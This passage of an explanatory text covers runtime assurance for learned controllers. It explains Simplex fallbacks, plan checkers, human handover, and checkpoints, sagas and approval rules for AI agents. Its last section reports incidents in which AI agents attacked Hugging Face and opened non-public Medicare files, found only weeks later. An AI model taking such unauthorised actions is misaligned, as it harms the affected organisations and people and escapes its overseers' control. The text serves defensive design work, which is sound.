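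One reason for the low speed is the wait before control returns to the network. Jäger and colleagues set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest time the fallback had needed in their simulations to settle back onto the path. A shorter wait would let the network drive more, but the robot might not have settled before the network took over.

The results also show how an estimate of the recoverable region can be wrong. Jäger and colleagues had simulated the fallback 1,190,700 times on random paths and calculated that the robot would stray at most 0.681 metres if the switch acted in time. It strayed 0.936 metres, because the test track had sharper corners than any of the random paths. This was still within the 1-metre limit, but it left only 6 centimetres of the planned 32-centimetre margin.

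### Giving control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control after a switch until someone re-enables the controller it replaced. Phan and colleagues' design returns control to the neural network automatically and retrains the network while the fallback is in control.

They tested this on a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another centimetre for what its sensors might miss, the fallback has to take over at 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The network gets control back only at 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five steps at top speed, so control cannot switch back and forth at every step.

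While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulator calculates what each command would have done, and training penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The fallback had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without any protection on 1,000 runs, both before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it gave an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller if they were placed differently.

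In a separate experiment with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks without the penalties. When one of these networks gave an unrecoverable command, the fallback's command replaced it, and the network learned only from the replacement. These networks gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands gave none. A fallback that corrects a network during training without penalizing it can therefore prevent it from learning what to avoid.

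### Checking the fallback's plan

Engineers cannot always prove a fallback safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation. At each step:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it to a complete plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill.
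3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it, and the machine carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the plan it stored before.

For the car, a plan could be the network's next command followed by full braking. If the check fails at the next step, the car carries out the rest of the stored plan and brakes. The machine always has a safe plan because the checker only replaces one safe plan with another. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both the network and the fallback are wrong, provided it starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct.

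They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. Their fallback was a set of neural networks derived from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. It was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and with three it let two come within 175 feet of each other, well below the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the checker and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

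The checker can also reduce unnecessary interventions. In a test with four aircraft, the collision-avoidance networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which took them far off their direct routes. With the checker, the aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet and flew straighter routes.

In these tests, the checker predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, so its predictions were exact. Real aircraft would need a margin for wind and measurement errors. In a simulation with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues calculated all positions the robots could reach under such uncertainty, which took about two milliseconds. Aircraft take more computation. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands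 every two seconds. Slow checks do not make the system unsafe, because it continues with the stored plan, but they reduce the network's influence on the flight.

### When the switch has wrong information

The braking rule needs the distance to the pedestrian. If the sensor reports a distance that is 3 metres too large, the car brakes too late and hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the switch has no distance to check and never calls the fallback. The induction argument relies on the switch having the true state s. A switch that relies on the pedestrian detector can correct errors made by the path-planning network, but not those made by the detector.

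The switch therefore needs a source of information that does not depend on the network. Nesti and colleagues gave the rover's camera images only to the untrusted part of the system, while the switch and the fallback used only LiDAR, which measures distances directly. This works in a corridor, where the rover has to avoid every object. On a road, LiDAR can show that something is ahead, but the car also has to determine whether to brake, since it should not brake for every floating plastic bag.

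*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the protective layer around large pretrained models in vehicles and robots. It warns that uncertainty in perception carries over into the description of the surroundings that all later components use. It recommends that a perception component attach an uncertainty estimate to everything it reports, and report "unknown" when its assumptions do not hold. The Simplex switch could then treat an unknown area as occupied, but this would not help when the detector misses a pedestrian with high confidence.

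A fallback can also be dangerous if it acts on wrong information. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter aircraft, prevents crashes into the ground by rolling the wings level and pulling up. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the system does not act if a component it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

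### When stopping is dangerous

A car can usually brake to a standstill, but stopping in a motorway lane may cause a collision. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a plan that first steers the car to the side of the road. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, but its safe state can be a circle that crosses no other aircraft's path, which it flies until a person decides what to do next. Fuel limits how long it can circle, so this safe state is only temporary. For spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues mention safe orbits.

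An artificial pancreas has an even weaker fallback. It measures the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin to lower it. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the device cannot take back a dose. It can only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues therefore had their switch run a simulation before each dose to check whether blood sugar would stay above the limit if the pump delivered nothing afterwards.

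One test used a simulated patient and a network that was deliberately trained badly. The fallback, which turns the insulin pump off, had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs, and the system retrained the network each time. The fallback was never needed in the remaining 9,600 runs. But only blood sugar that was too low counted as unsafe in this test. If the pump stays off for long, blood sugar rises too high, so this fallback is safe only for a limited time. The guarantee also depends on how well the model matches the patient, whose response to insulin can change.

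### Handing over to a person

When no automatic fallback can handle a situation, designers often plan to hand control to a person. The braking rule still applies, but t now includes the time the driver needs to look up, understand the situation and act. If this takes five seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before it starts to brake and needs 83 metres in total to stop, five times as much as with automatic braking. At 100 km/h, it needs 194 metres. Designers cannot use the average driver's reaction time, because about half of drivers would then react too late.

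A person may not react at all. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, who was flying another aircraft, told him three times by radio to recover. The automatic system, Auto GCAS, was the fallback for the pilot, who was the unproved controller in this case. It levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

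Auto GCAS intervenes so late because pilots would otherwise find it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from these choices that an automatic recovery does not disturb pilots if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A switch to a fallback that comes this late to avoid false alarms has to be automatic, because 1.5 seconds is too short to hand control to someone who is not paying attention.

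If a person has to make the decision, the machine should first reach a state in which it can wait safely. After an emergency stop in Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network could not resume until an operator confirmed that it could. The operator's delay did not affect safety because the rover was standing still.

### Undoing the actions of software agents

An AI agent that works with files, databases and e-mail can take actions that cannot be undone. Engineers can prepare for errors by saving *checkpoints*, copies of everything the agent can change. Suppose the system saves one every 20 steps and the agent deletes the wrong folder at step 150. If somebody notices at once, the system can roll back to step 140 and lose ten steps of work. If nobody notices until step 190, it still has to return to step 140, because the folder is already missing from the checkpoints at steps 160 and 180. Rollback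 therefore works only if the system keeps checkpoints for longer than an error can remain undetected.

A checkpoint should include the agent's notes and conversation as well as the files. If rollback restores only the files, the agent may continue as if it had finished work that no longer exists. If rollback restores all three, the agent has the same information as before and may repeat the mistake, so engineers should add a record of what went wrong.

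Rollback does not undo changes to other people's systems. If an agent has booked a hotel room, restoring its files does not cancel the booking. The agent needs a *compensating action*, which reverses the effect of an earlier action. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to organise such actions, using a method they called a saga. Engineers divide a long task into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and prepare a compensating action for each (C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on). If T₄ fails, the system carries out C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

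For a business trip, the agent might reserve a flight, book a hotel and pay for both, then find that the conference is full. It would request a refund, cancel the hotel and release the flight. The result is acceptable but doesn't fully restore the original situation, since the hotel may keep a fee and another guest may have gone elsewhere. A compensating action can also fail halfway, so the system must be able to repeat it without harm. It can safely send "cancel booking 417" twice, but not "refund 100 euros", unless the payment service recognises the second request as a duplicate.

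Suppose an agent reserves disk space for whichever of two files a user decides to upload, using the network that approximates the larger of two numbers to set the amount. For files of 4 and 93 gigabytes, it reserves 92.79 gigabytes. Before the upload, the system can roll back by cancelling the reservation or compensate by reserving another 0.21 gigabytes. If the upload has already cut off the end of the larger file and the user has deleted the original, neither action can restore the missing data.

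Actions that cannot be undone need approval first. The system lets the agent act if there is a tested way to undo the action and otherwise asks a person, a rule that resembles Black-Box Simplex. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, three of them irreversible, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each request. Reviewing every action would take 100 minutes, while reviewing only the three would take 90 seconds. Reviewing everything could also be less safe, because a person who has confirmed a hundred harmless requests may stop reading them.

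The difficult part is deciding which actions are irreversible. A car's switch can calculate a braking distance, but nobody has an accurate model of how people and other computers will react to an agent's message. A cautious system would treat any action as irreversible unless engineers have shown otherwise. It could also delay some actions, for instance by holding every outgoing e-mail for ten minutes so that it can be cancelled without side effects. Pausing the agent while it waits is usually safe, but if it stops between taking money from one account and adding it to another, the money is missing until somebody completes or reverses the transfer.

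Delays and checkpoints help only if somebody detects the error in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified them on 20 July. By then, an operator that keeps checkpoints of its agents' work for seven days would have had none left from before the attack.

In the other incident, on 18 June, an agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. Opening a file need not change it, so a rollback may have nothing to restore. No compensating action can make the contents confidential again. A system that asks for approval only before an agent changes or deletes something would have allowed this action.
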